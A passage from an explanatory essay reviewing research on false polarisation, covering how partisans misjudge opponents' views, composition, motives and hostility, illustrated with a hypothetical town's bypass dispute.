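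When a group's average guess about its opponents' views is accurate, its members may know their opponents well, or their errors may cancel out. Suppose a pollster in Brackwell asks opponents of the bypass whether lorries near the school are dangerous, and 80% agree. Four supporters guess 20%, 30%, 50% and 60%. Their average is 40%, so the perception gap is 40 points. The pollster then asks opponents whether the town needs no new roads at all, and 40% agree. This time the supporters guess 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. The average is again 40%, so the gap is zero, although each supporter is wrong by 10 or 30 points.

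### Imagined distance between two sides

Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995), in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, recruited 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life members of campus groups in the summer of 1989, when abortion cases were pending before the US Supreme Court. Participants read six stories about women who chose an abortion. The researchers designed three to attract sympathy, such as one about a pregnancy after a rape, and three to attract less, such as one about a pregnancy that threatened a career. Participants rated their own sympathy for each woman and then guessed how typical pro-choice and pro-life students would rate theirs.

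Averaged over the six stories, the two sides' ratings differed by 2.0 points, but pro-choice participants had assumed a difference of 3.3 and pro-life participants 3.7. The pro-life group felt more sympathy than either side expected, and the pro-choice group felt less, so people misjudged their own side as well as the other.

Robinson and colleagues explain this by naive realism, the conviction that one sees things as they are. Someone with this conviction assumes that reasonable people would agree with them, and attributes disagreement to ideology or self-interest. Participants thought that ideology drove their own views less than it drove other people's, including their allies', so they expected everyone else to be more extreme and consistent than they were themselves. In a second study, about an incident of interracial violence in Howard Beach, New York, people who took neither side also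 overestimated the difference between liberals and conservatives.

The samples were small. The participants were activists, who probably held stronger views than most people on their side, which should have made the difference harder to overestimate. But the word "typical" is ambiguous, and some may have taken it to mean the purest example of a pro-life student, in which case they were answering a different question. McCracken and McGlone's *Naive Realism in the Unmarried Cohabitation Controversy in the United States* used similar stories about unmarried couples and found the same pattern.

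The political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra found false polarisation in a nationally representative sample of Americans, meaning that people thought the public was more divided by party than it was. According to The Penn Gazette, they compared people's own positions on issues such as immigration and capital gains tax with their estimates for "typical" Democrats and Republicans. Tartaglione and de-Wit (2024), in *How the manner in which data is visualized affects and corrects (mis)perceptions*, cite evidence that Americans have made this mistake for more than three decades. In the election surveys covering those decades, people who saw the most polarisation were also the most likely to vote, donate to campaigns and try to change other people's minds.

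### Who belongs to each party

People also misjudge who their opponents are. Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, asked Americans what share of each party belongs to groups that people associate with it. On average, respondents thought 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when 6% were, and 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when 2% did. According to Twin Cities PBS's *How Well Do You Know the Other Party?*, the 1,000 respondents overestimated every category.

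People also overestimated how many members of their own party belonged to certain groups, though usually by less than the other side did. Republicans estimated that 38% of Democrats were gay, bisexual or transgender, while Democrats estimated 29%. Republicans thought 44% of Democrats were trade union members and Democrats thought 37%, when the true figure was 11%.

One explanation is that people remember what distinguishes a group and mistake it for what is common in the group. Suppose 3% of bypass supporters in Brackwell own haulage firms and no opponents do. Every haulier in the town is then a supporter, so people can correctly guess a haulier's view. But 97% of supporters are not hauliers. An opponent who thinks the typical supporter is a haulier has confused the share of hauliers who support the bypass with the share of supporters who are hauliers.

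People tend to overestimate small percentages of almost anything, so they could make errors like these without misunderstanding the parties. They could also know better and exaggerate for effect. Ahler and Sood ran experiments to test both explanations and concluded that the misperceptions are genuine and specific to the parties.

### How many opponents hold extreme views

The best-known measurement is in *The Perception Gap* (Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon, 2019), a report by More in Common, a group that works against social division. The report uses a survey of 2,100 Americans taken in the week after the 2018 midterm elections. Democrats and Republicans each responded to a different set of seven statements, and estimated what percentage of the other party agreed with each statement in the other party's set.

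The report classes a view as extreme if the other side would see it that way, and as mainstream otherwise. A Republican who denies that racism still exists counts as extreme, and so does a Democrat who wants completely open borders. On average, each party thought about 55% of its opponents held extreme views, but the true figure was about 30%. The size of the error varied widely between statements.

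| Mainstream view | Share who hold it | Other party's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans: properly controlled immigration can be good for America | 85% | 52% |
| Republicans: racism still exists in America | 79% | 51% |
| Republicans: Donald Trump is a flawed person | 48% | 47% |
| Republicans: people are right to be concerned about climate change | 46% | 44% |
| Democrats: it is false that most police are bad people | 85% | 48% |
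| Democrats: the US should not have completely open borders | 71% | 38% |
| Democrats: the US should not abolish its immigration enforcement agency | 53% | 40% |

The average estimates vary much less than the true figures, staying between 37% and 54% for all 14 statements. Someone who answered 45% every time would have been wrong by an average of 21 points about Republicans and 26 points about Democrats, close to the actual gaps of 19 and 27. People who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess near the middle. Most of the mainstream views in this survey had support well above half, so guesses near the middle make opponents look extreme. The gap almost disappears for the two statements on which Republicans were about evenly split.

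Yudkin and colleagues reply that the misperceptions can't come only from trouble with numbers, because the most accurate group was the politically disengaged, who had the least education. But someone who knew nothing and always answered 50% would miss by about 18 points on average, and the two thirds of Americans whom the report calls the "Exhausted Majority", which includes the disengaged, missed by 16. Independents' estimates averaged 53% for Republicans and 51% for Democrats, so they did about as well as if they had always answered 50%. The disengaged may be accurate mainly because they have no firm picture of either party.

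The most committed partisans have a definite but mistaken picture of the other party. Guessing does not explain their estimates, which are far below half. Progressive Activists, the most left-wing of the seven groups into which the report divides Americans, thought that 26% of Republicans believe many Muslims are good Americans, when 70% do. Devoted Conservatives, the most right-wing group, thought that 29% of Democrats reject open borders, when 71% do. Together, these two groups make up about 14% of Americans.

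Among party members in general, holding more partisan views was only weakly correlated with misjudging opponents (0.10 for Democrats and 0.24 for Republicans). More educated Democrats were less accurate, though the survey can't show whether education was the cause. Those with a postgraduate degree were three times as inaccurate as those who had not finished high school, perhaps because highly educated Democrats more often said that almost all their friends shared their politics. Republicans showed no such pattern.

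Because the two parties judged different statements, the report can't show which of them understands the other better. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) avoids this problem for one subject, green consumption, by asking 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans the same six questions. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support for green products by 1.49 standard deviations, enough to make the average Republican look like an opponent of such products instead of a moderate supporter. Republicans' error about Democrats was 0.24 standard deviations, though Republicans might make the larger error on a different subject.

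More recent surveys by the same organisation found larger gaps on some questions. Oshinski, in *What We Get Wrong About Each Other*, reports that in 2022, 93% of Republicans agreed that Americans have a responsibility to learn from their past. Democrats estimated 35%, which is too low to be explained by unsure respondents guessing around 50%. Similarly, 92% of Democrats wanted every student to learn what the country's founding documents did for freedom and equality, but Republicans estimated 45%.

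According to Deseret News (2024), the organisation then surveyed 5,005 people in the week after the 2024 election and compared what voters cared about most with what others thought they cared about most. Voters in both parties cared most about inflation, but many Americans believed that Democrats cared most about abortion and transgender policy and that Republicans cared most about immigration. This result doesn't depend on how well people guess percentages, so the doubt about numbers near the middle doesn't apply to it.

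More in Common accepts that other statements would have produced other gaps, and considers the exact size of a gap less important than which people have the larger ones. That is reasonable, but people repeat the headline figure of 55% against 30% much more often than the caveat. The figure is based on only 14 statements, which the researchers picked to cover a range of recent political issues.

### Agreement about which hate speech to remove

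People's broad principles don't reliably predict their views on particular cases. The Bulwark's *Is the Other Party "the Enemy"?* cites a June 2025 survey in which 85% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats called freedom of speech "unconditional". Each party guessed that only a little over half of the other would say so. But when researchers asked Americans to judge specific posts, most were willing to remove some.

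In December 2023, Solomon, Hall and colleagues asked 3,357 Americans to imagine running a social media platform (*Illusory interparty disagreement*, 2024). Each participant saw four descriptions of a user's hostile posts and decided whether to remove the posts and whether to deactivate the account. The researchers randomly varied the group under attack, the user's party, the user's position in society, and the severity of the language (from criticism to incitement) to estimate how much each affected the decisions. Participants then guessed what typical members of each party would do.

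Solomon and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats were both more willing to remove posts attacking Black or Jewish people than posts attacking white people. The researchers had expected Republicans to give priority to protecting white people and Democrats to protecting minorities. Both parties were also more willing to act when the language was more severe, and neither was harder on posts by members of the other party. Their priorities differed mainly over Palestinians, since only Democrats were more willing to remove attacks on them than attacks on white people.

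Participants expected less agreement than this. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on white people and underestimated how often they would remove attacks on Black people. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove attacks on white people, and greatly underestimated how often they would remove attacks on Jewish people. Republicans were fairly accurate about attacks on Black people and Palestinians.

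The parties do disagree about how much to remove. Democrats were usually 10 to 20 points more likely to act, and 25 points more likely to remove dehumanising posts. A Republican who believes Democrats favour more moderation is therefore right. The disagreement is illusory only about the order of priorities.

### The other side's arguments

People can know how many of their opponents hold a view and still be wrong about why they hold it. In a June 2023 survey experiment with 2,007 participants in Norway, the opposing sides fell somewhere between being able to state each other's case and being unable to.

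The subject was whether it should be easier or harder for people from outside Europe to gain residence in Norway. Participants first wrote the best argument for their own view. Some, chosen at random, then wrote the best argument they could think of for the other side. The rest imagined an opponent and wrote the argument that person would think best. Everyone then rated the counterargument they had written from −3 (very bad) to 3 (very good).

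| Participants' own view | Best argument they could think of for the other side | Argument they thought an opponent would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Residence should be easier | 0.02 | −0.99 |
| Residence should be harder | 0.71 | −0.01 |

Participants could think of a respectable opposing argument, but they didn't expect their opponents to use it. They were also wrong about what their opponents did argue. Supporters of easier immigration often wrote about protecting refugees and about shortages of workers, especially in health care, but sceptics imagined them wanting to share Norway's good fortune with the whole world. Sceptics wrote mostly about language teaching and the limited capacity of local councils to integrate newcomers, while supporters imagined them as afraid of foreign cultures.

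Norwegians on each side of the immigration debate imagined their opponents' arguments, and a text classifier was trained to tell these from real ones. It was right 72% of the time for arguments in favour of immigration and 81% for arguments against, compared with 50% by chance. It classified only 33% of the imagined arguments in favour, and 22% of those against, as real. Participants came closer to their opponents' reasoning when they looked for the best opposing argument instead of imagining what their opponents thought. The classifier then classified 65% of the sceptics' attempts, and 55% of the supporters', as real.

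The classifier may have picked up phrases that people use when describing someone else, although a separate comparison of the themes in the arguments gave broadly the same picture. Sceptics may also have given presentable reasons and kept less presentable ones to themselves, in which case supporters guessed their real motives correctly. But the strongest sceptics, who would have had the most to hide, wrote arguments closer to what supporters expected than milder sceptics did. This also means that supporters' picture of sceptics fits some of them reasonably well, and that their mistake was to apply it to the rest.

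### Distance as each group sees it

All these studies treat the distance between two groups as a fact that people get right or wrong. *How opinion variation among in-groups can skew perceptions of ideological polarization* (Steiglechner, Smaldino and Merico, 2025) argues that the less people differ within their own group, the larger a given difference of opinion seems to them.

For a single question, their model divides the distance between two opinions by the standard deviation of opinion in the observer's own group:

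perceived distance = |my opinion − your opinion| ÷ standard deviation in my group

Suppose an Aldery supporter rates the bypass 7 out of 10 and an opponent rates it 3. If the standard deviation among supporters is 2, the supporter sees the opponent as 4 ÷ 2 = 2 standard deviations away. If supporters' ratings later become more alike and their standard deviation falls to 1, the supporter sees the same opponent as 4 standard deviations away, although neither has changed their mind. If the standard deviation among opponents is still 2, the opponent still sees a distance of 2.

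With several questions, the model also takes into account which opinions go together in the observer's group. If C is the covariance matrix of the group's answers, which records how much each answer varies and how the answers vary together, then:

perceived distance² = (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (xᵢ − xⱼ)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the lists of answers given by the observer and the other person. Suppose the answers to two questions correlate at 0.46, and the other person differs from the observer by one standard deviation on each. The perceived distance is 1.17 if both answers differ in the same direction, and 1.92 if they differ in opposite directions, because that combination is rarer in the group. So an opponent whose opinions commonly go together can seem closer than someone who holds an unusual mix.

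Steiglechner and colleagues call the observer's scale a "lens". To measure polarisation over time, they average the perceived distance over all pairs of people, which gives a figure D(opinions, lenses), and split the change between two dates into two parts:

change caused by opinions = D(new opinions, old lenses) − D(old opinions, old lenses)

change caused by lenses = D(new opinions, new lenses) − D(new opinions, old lenses)

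Suppose the Aldery opponent moves from 3 to 2 while the supporters close ranks. The distance the supporter perceives grows from 2 units to 5. The opponent's move adds 0.5 (5/2 − 4/2), and the supporters closing ranks adds 2.5 (5/1 − 5/2). The supporter would feel that the town is rapidly dividing, mostly because of changes on their own side.

The method was applied to German respondents in the European Social Survey in 2016/17, 2021 and 2023. They rated on five-point scales how worried they were about climate change and how far they thought human activity causes it. Each person's own group was the people who felt closest to the same party. For the half who felt close to no party, everybody counted as their own group.

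Germans' opinions moved steadily apart by the ordinary measure. With people's lenses fixed as they were in 2016/17, perceived disagreement rose by roughly 10%. If people had updated their lenses at once, they would have seen a bigger rise by 2021 and then hardly any change from 2021 to 2023. Supporters of the Greens had become more alike by 2021, so in the model they saw more polarisation than any other group. Supporters of the liberal FDP saw almost none, although the two groups would have seen nearly the same amount with fixed lenses.

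These are predictions about perception, because nobody asked the respondents how far apart Germans seemed to them. Steiglechner and colleagues say that the model still needs testing, and that they don't know how quickly people notice change in their own group. The 2021 survey ran online because of the pandemic, so some of that year's change may come from the method. Supporters of the far-right AfD were also underrepresented, making up 2.2% of the sample although 7.9% of eligible Germans voted for the party that year.

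If the model is right, correcting people's estimates would leave part of false polarisation in place. Even if a Green supporter and an FDP supporter both knew exactly what every German thinks about the climate, the Green supporter would still see a wider split. In the model, this difference arises even without dislike of the other side.

### Answers that people don't mean

A perception gap is the difference between two survey answers, and either may be insincere. Hannon argues in *Disagreement or Badmouthing?* that many apparent political disagreements are a kind of cheering, in which people answer factual questions in whatever way praises their party or insults the other. Researchers showed almost 700 Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017 and asked which showed more people. Trump supporters were seven times as likely as Clinton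 voters to pick the 2017 photograph, which showed a half-empty space, and 26% of Trump supporters with a college degree picked it. Hannon doubts that the people who gave this answer believed it.

Experiments that pay people for correct answers give stronger evidence. John Bullock and colleagues found that small payments for correct answers shrank the differences between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions by at least 60%, and by 80% to 100% when the researchers also paid a smaller sum to people who admitted they didn't know. Hannon notes two objections. The first, from Neil Levy and Robert Ross, is that paid respondents may give the answer they expect the researchers to reward. Hannon replies that questions such as whether unemployment has risen have no obvious official answer. The second is that a study by Peterson and Iyengar found that cheering inflates partisan differences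 only modestly, though Hannon suspects that its payments were too small.

Insincere survey answers could make a perception gap look smaller or larger than it is. If some Republicans who know that racism exists deny it to annoy a pollster, the true share who believe it exists is above 79%, and Democrats' estimates are further from the truth than the survey shows. If some Democrats give a low estimate as an insult, their real beliefs are closer to the truth than they appear. A researcher can't tell from the size of the gap alone which of these happened.

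*Do you really believe that?* compares people's stated attitudes with their paid estimates. Democrats agreed more than Republicans that temperatures in the United States have risen over the past century, but when participants could earn money for an accurate estimate of the rise, the parties' answers no longer differed significantly. Yet each party had expected the other's paid estimates to differ along party lines. This supports Hannon, since part of the disagreement disappeared with payment for accuracy. It also suggests that people mistake the other side's partisan cheering for sincere belief, in which case insincere answers would cause perception gaps as well as distort measurements of them.

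### How far apart people really are

Hannon also relies on the view that ordinary Americans have hardly moved apart on the issues, but the evidence supports this less well. *Visualizing "We the People"* (Schirch and Goldberg, 2026) summarises Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans with consistently liberal or consistently conservative views roughly doubled between 1994 and 2017, while the overlap between the parties nearly disappeared. The k-means measure of Young and colleagues also rose. Much of this may be growing consistency, as Fiorina argues, but the parties' supporters do differ more than they did in the 1990s, though people can still exaggerate the difference.

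In *A political spectrograph*, American respondents placed the average voter of each party on a scale from liberal to conservative, and their placements generally matched the sample's self-reports. Strong Democrats overestimated how conservative the average Republican was. But every group, and strong Republicans most of all, underestimated how liberal the average Democrat was, which is the opposite of false polarisation.

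This need not contradict the other studies, because an average doesn't show how opinions are spread. If every member of a party sits at 7 on a ten-point scale, someone who imagines half of them at 4 and half at 10 has the average right but greatly overestimates the number of extremists. Yudkin and colleagues asked about shares of people, so their results can show this kind of error.

According to *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, by Druckman, Klar and colleagues, Americans who hear the words "Democrats" or "Republican Party" think of politically engaged ideologues, who are not typical of either party's voters. Some of the perception gap may therefore also arise because respondents were thinking of different people from those the researchers surveyed. Supporters of the bypass in Brackwell may be thinking of the six opponents who speak at every council meeting. They may describe those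 six accurately and be wrong only about how many of the other 4,994 opponents are like them.

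## What people get wrong about the other side's motives and hostility

Brackwell's bypass supporters could learn exactly how many opponents hold each opinion and still believe that those opponents only want to protect the view from their back windows. That belief is a motive attribution, which explains someone's opinion by a supposed motive instead of by their reasons. People can also misjudge hostility, for instance by overestimating how much the other side dislikes them.

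### From disagreement to suspicion

Lee Ross and Andrew Ward, two of the psychologists behind the abortion study by Robinson and colleagues, described naive realism as a series of steps, which a Brackwell supporter might take like this:

1. I see the bypass question as it really is, and my wishes haven't coloured my view.
2. Any reasonable person with the same information will therefore see it as I do.
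3. So anyone who disagrees is uninformed, can't reason properly, or is biased by something like ideology or self-interest.

The first step feels true to almost everyone, because people rarely notice their own assumptions. The third step leaves out the possibility that the opponent is responding properly to different evidence or assumptions. Anna and Ben read identical reports and reached opposite conclusions because they differed in how much they trusted the source, and neither was uninformed, irrational or biased.

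People who leave out that possibility can become more suspicious of their opponents by talking to them. Suppose a supporter thinks there is an 80% chance that an opponent is uninformed and a 20% chance that the opponent is acting from self-interest. Each explanation of the traffic figures has a 75% chance of changing an uninformed person's mind and no chance of changing a self-interested person's. The supporter explains them twice, and the opponent still disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the probability of self-interest rises to 50% after the first attempt and 80% after the second.

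Suppose the supporter had instead started with a 40% chance that the opponent was uninformed, a 40% chance that the opponent had good reasons of their own, and the same 20% chance of self-interest. If an opponent with good reasons would also still disagree after hearing the explanation, two failed attempts raise the probability of self-interest only to 32%.

Glenn Reeder and colleagues looked for this kind of suspicion in 2005, during the American debate over the Iraq war. According to the summary reprinted in the blog post *Are people who disagree with you inherently evil?*, opponents of the war saw more selfish motives behind it than supporters did. The pattern was similar when people rated ordinary citizens' motives for their views on the war. It also appeared with issues such as abortion and gay marriage, but there mostly among people who were highly involved in the issue.

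When two groups explain the same people's conduct differently, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which, or that either reasoned badly. Someone who thinks the case for a war was weak has some reason to suspect that something else persuaded the war's supporters. As with Dellsén's argument about trust, though, that reason may be very slight.

### Love for one's own side, hate for the other

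In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked Israelis and Palestinians how far love of one's own group and hatred of the other group motivate each side. In telephone interviews, 497 Israelis rated how well each motive explained why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. In face-to-face interviews, 1,266 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza answered the same questions. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (the motive certainly doesn't explain the support) to 4 (it certainly does).

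| Motive | The group's own account | The other side's account |
|---|---|---|
| Israelis' love of Israel | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Israelis' hatred of Palestinians | 2.30 | 3.45 |
| Palestinians' love of Palestine | 3.34 | 2.23 |
| Palestinians' hatred of Israelis | 3.29 | 3.27 |

Each side said that love moved its own people more than hate did, and that hate moved the other side more than love did. Waytz and colleagues call this a bias, meaning a tendency and not necessarily an error. Israelis rated Palestinians' hatred almost exactly as Palestinians did but, if both sides answered honestly, underestimated their love. Palestinians' ratings of Israelis differed from Israelis' own mainly on hatred. Honesty is hard to check because the two societies may differ in how acceptable it is to admit hatred. Waytz and colleagues suggest that it may be more acceptable among people with less power.

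The same researchers asked 285 Americans how much love for its own members (empathy, compassion and kindness) and hate for the other party (dislike, indifference and hatred) motivate each party in political conflict. On a seven-point scale, people rated their own party 4.47 for love and 3.63 for hate, and the opposing party 3.53 for love and 4.56 for hate. But only 19% of the sample leaned Republican, so most ratings of "my party" were of Democrats and most ratings of "the other party" were of Republicans. A real difference between the parties could therefore have produced part of the result. Waytz and colleagues found no meaningful difference between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, but about 54 Republicans are too few to rule one out.

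In their last experiment, the researchers told all 331 American participants that they would compare each person's ratings of the other party with that party's own answers. Half the participants could also win $12 for accuracy.

| Rating of the opposing party | Love | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 3.89 | 5.27 |
| Chance of a bonus | 4.70 | 4.35 |

The bonus reversed the pattern. It may have made people think harder about their opponents, or stop insulting them, as in the experiments on partisan cheering that Hannon describes. But to earn the bonus, participants had to predict what opponents would say about themselves, and most people expect others to describe their own motives favourably. Participants could therefore have raised their ratings for love without thinking any better of the other party.

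Participants with a chance of a bonus were also more optimistic about political agreement than those without one (3.52 against 3.14 on a seven-point scale) and less inclined to think that their opponents could never change, so some of them seem to have changed their minds a little. The two groups' willingness to negotiate didn't differ significantly.

In a further Israeli survey, Waytz and colleagues tried to make some participants more sympathetic by asking them to picture a typical Palestinian caring for family and grieving for a loved one. These participants attributed as much hatred, relative to love, to Palestinians as the others did.

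One explanation is that people show affection mostly among friends and anger mostly in front of rivals, so outsiders see more of a group's anger than its members do. Fear could also play a part. In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, participants who felt more threatened by the other group attributed worse motives to it, but threat made no difference to how they rated their own group's motives. The errors may not be specific to opponents. In *The Worst-Motive Fallacy*, 323 people read stories about fictional characters with several motives and expected them to act on the worst one.

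### Stupid, evil or cold

Naive realists can explain disagreement by assuming their opponents are uninformed or confused, and Americans seem to choose that explanation more readily than wickedness. The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that conservatives think liberals are stupid and liberals think conservatives are evil. Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022), in *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, tested his claim in four studies with 1,660 people. Participants rated each side on six descriptions of poor thinking, such as "illogical", and six of bad character, such as "have bad intentions".

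In the study with a representative sample, 633 Democrats and Republicans rated the opposing party's unintelligence at an average of 4.35 out of 7 and its immorality at 3.98. They rated their own party at 2.00 and 1.89. Contrary to Krauthammer, both sides saw their opponents as more unintelligent than immoral, and the other three studies had the same result. In one of those, North Carolinians explained why each side had voted as it did on six amendments to the state constitution.

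In a Pew Research Center poll, by contrast, more people judged the other party immoral than unintelligent. Among Republicans, 55% thought Democrats more immoral than the average American and 36% thought them less intelligent. Among Democrats judging Republicans, the figures were 47% and 38%. Hartman and colleagues suspect that the comparison with an "average American" affected the answers, because such a person is hard to imagine when about half the country is on the other side. An Axios poll that let people pick from a list of adjectives supported Hartman and colleagues, with more people choosing "ignorant" than "evil".

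The ranking therefore depends partly on the question. It is also weaker evidence about how people talk to each other than it seems, because one of the six descriptions of poor thinking was "can't be reasoned with". Someone who believes that about an opponent has as little reason to start a discussion as someone who thinks the opponent is wicked.

The distance between two people's beliefs only partly explains why one thinks badly of the other. In *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo asked 238 Americans to rate how true three statements about science, religion, politics or morality were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then saw where 12 invented people stood on the same scale and rated how much they disagreed with each one. They also rated each person's competence, warmth, bias and similarity to themselves, and how hard it was to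 see things from that person's point of view.

A model based on the distance between two beliefs, and whether they fell on opposite sides of the midpoint, predicted disagreement much better when it also included how extreme the participant's own belief was. On the researchers' measure of predictive accuracy, the model without extremity fell 161 points short of the best model, and the model with it fell 14 points short. People with extreme beliefs tended to see either total agreement or total disagreement. Including extremity also improved predictions of who would seem cold, incompetent or biased.

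The participants knew only each invented person's position on a slider, so they could not have based these judgements on anyone's reasons. This shows that people can infer character from very little information, although answers about strangers with no history may not apply to neighbours. The warmth and competence questions also asked how people who shared the participant's perspective would see the stranger, which isn't quite the participant's own opinion. Oktar and colleagues point out that the inference can be sensible, because someone with an extreme view on vaccination may rightly expect to disagree with a moderate about other things, such as personal freedom.

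### What each side thinks the other feels about it

A meta-perception is a belief about what the other side thinks or feels about one's own side. *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts* (Lees and Cikara, 2019) tested such beliefs in seven experiments and a survey, with 4,282 participants in total. In the first experiment, 408 Democrats and Republicans read about a party trying to change a rule at the other's expense, for example by making a governor from the other party disclose tax records. Some read that the opposing party was doing this and rated how much they disliked it. Others read that their own party was doing it and guessed how much a member of the opposing party would dislike it.

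The guesses were far too high. If the real reaction had averaged 50 on the 100-point scale, the estimated error would mean a guess of about 82. In a sample of 536 people matched to the US population, the equivalent guess was about 68. The researchers excluded another 364 people who couldn't say which party had acted, so that sample consists of careful readers.

Variations on the experiment show what the error depends on:

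* **No party names:** When participants guessed how "Party B" would react to "Party A", they overestimated its dislike about as much. Knowledge of real Republicans or Democrats can't explain an error that appears without them.
* **Helpful actions:** When a party gave up an advantage, 499 participants guessed the other side's reaction about right. The error may be limited to competition.
* **Men and women:** In conflicts such as opening a single-sex choir to everyone, women overestimated how much men would mind. Men's guesses about women were roughly right, but only because women really did mind more.
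* **One's own side:** People also overestimated how much members of their own party would dislike what the opposing party did, though by less. Part of the error therefore concerns other people in general.

Survey participants who expected a stronger reaction were also more likely to think the other party was deliberately obstructing the process. This may be because people who expect hostility look for obstruction, or equally because people who already believe the other party is being obstructive expect hostility.

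Lees and Cikara treat people's ratings of their own reactions as accurate, but acknowledge that some people may have understated them. If men minded losing an advantage more than they admitted, women misjudged men's reactions less than the results suggest.

Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, measured general hostility in a representative sample of 1,056 Americans and a second sample of 2,707. Democrats and Republicans disliked and dehumanised each other equally, and each thought the other's hostility was about twice as strong as it was. The most liberal Democrats and the most conservative Republicans exaggerated most. People who thought the other party despised them wanted less contact with its members and more strongly supported policies that would break democratic norms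 to benefit their own party.

The real hostility was sizeable. Landry et al. (2021) report from the same research that each party rated the other about 21 points less human. If the exaggeration were corrected, people would still believe, correctly, that many of their opponents look down on them.

Later evidence suggests that the exaggeration varies over time and with the question asked. *Why partisans feel hated* (Lees, Cikara and Druckman, 2024) used surveys of the same 4,389 Americans before and after the 2020 presidential election. People rated the other party from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest) and guessed how the other party's typical voter would rate theirs.

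| | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' rating of Republicans | 18.9 | 22.2 |
| Republicans' rating of Democrats | 17.8 | 20.8 |
| Median overestimate of the other side's dislike | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| Share who overestimated it | 59% | 67% |

Before the election, the average guess didn't differ significantly from the true rating, even though most people guessed too low and so overestimated dislike. The scale partly explains this. If the true rating is 18, a guess can be at most 18 points too low but up to 82 points too high, so a few guesses that are far too high can offset many that are slightly too low. The error grew after the election, mostly because real dislike fell by about three points while people guessed that it had risen by about one.

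Because Lees and colleagues followed the same people over time, they could ask separately whether people who differ from each other in some way also differ in accuracy, and whether a person becomes more or less accurate when something about them changes. The answers can differ. For example, runners have lower resting heart rates than other people, but anyone's heart rate rises when they start running.

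People who disliked the other party more also overestimated its dislike of their own side more, and those whose own dislike grew between the surveys became less accurate. People with more friends and relatives in the other party were slightly less accurate than others, but gaining or losing such ties made no detectable difference to a person's accuracy.

Lees and colleagues focus mostly on posting about politics online. People who posted a lot were no more or less accurate about the other side than people who posted little. Lees and colleagues report that people who began to post more became more accurate, but this effect was tiny and its margin of error included zero, so it is weak evidence that posting improves accuracy. The results do count against the simple view that people who post a lot must have a distorted picture of the other side. Tracking changes within the same person rules out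 fixed traits such as personality as an explanation, but other things also changed around the election, whose loser never conceded.

### Why a bad motive ends the discussion

A mistake about someone's position is fairly easy to correct by talking. If a Brackwell supporter wrongly believes that an opponent wants no new roads anywhere, the opponent can say that a route further south would be fine. But if the supporter thinks the opponent is acting from self-interest, the supporter can dismiss that reply as a delaying tactic.

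A supporter of the bypass who thinks an opponent is dishonest learns little from what the opponent says, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose the supporter puts the chance that the bypass will fill with traffic at 50%, and an opponent says that it will. An honest opponent would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, while a self-interested one would say so either way. If the supporter is 90% sure that the opponent is honest, the remark raises the supporter's probability to 75%. If the supporter is only 10% sure, it rises to 52%, which gives the supporter little reason to listen. The supporter could still check the opponent's arguments on their merits, but people seldom do that for someone they think is lying.

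The suspicion is also hard to disprove in conversation, because an honest opponent and a skilled deceiver may say the same things. *When Cooperation and Compromise Fail* reports five studies of people judging someone who disagreed with them. The researchers expected an honest attempt to compromise to improve these judgements, but participants still thought the person was less moral, less trustworthy and worse motivated than someone who agreed.

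*Why Disagreement Obstructs Constructive Dialogue* reports four studies in which people who held an opinion as a matter of moral conviction were more likely to think that their opponents cared less about morality than they did. People who thought this also tended to distrust their opponents, want to keep their distance and be less willing to work with them. In a survey of 498 Israelis, Waytz and colleagues found that the more people saw Palestinians as motivated by hatred rather than love, the less willing they were to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and the more convinced they were that Palestinians could never change (0.27).

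These correlations are modest, and people who have already given up on negotiating may attribute bad motives to their opponents to justify it. The bonus experiment is a better test of cause. Participants' views of their opponents' motives improved and they became more optimistic, but they were not clearly more willing to negotiate. The argument that suspicion removes the reason to listen is therefore stronger than the experimental evidence that reducing suspicion makes people talk.

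### When a harsh judgement is accurate

Some people do argue from self-interest or hatred, and some contractors do bribe councils. Someone who notices this is right, and advice to assume good faith could leave them worse informed. Researchers may tend to overlook such cases. According to Erdogan and colleagues, social psychologists seldom study differences in policy preferences directly, and treat polarisation more as a distortion in how people see their opponents than as a disagreement over facts.

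Törnberg (2026) makes a political version of this objection in *It's Not Polarization; It's the Radicalization of the Political Right*, arguing that "polarisation" suggests two sides pushing each other apart symmetrically, while in many democracies one side has changed. In the US Congress, the gap between the parties widened mainly because Republicans moved to the right. In Hungary, the governing party Fidesz rewrote the constitution and took control of courts and media, and its opponents did nothing equivalent. Mainstream parties in western Europe have often responded to the radical right by adopting some of its positions, moving towards it rather than away.

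If this is right, hostility is a symptom of one side's turn against democracy, and calls for civility and compromise treat the symptom while making that turn respectable. Finding that both sides dislike each other equally would not refute this argument, because Törnberg argues that such measures equate "anger at authoritarianism with authoritarian anger".

The objection is strongest against the inference that equal dislike makes both sides equally to blame. It is weaker against the findings on misperception, because most of Törnberg's evidence concerns parties and leaders, while Moore-Berg and colleagues and Lees and Cikara asked about ordinary partisans. Törnberg does cite survey evidence that a significant minority of Republicans endorse political violence, but it would still be wrong to attribute that view to most Republicans. Which side has moved also depends on what one measures. On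 the 14 issues that Young and colleagues studied, the left-leaning half of the American public accounted for most of the change.

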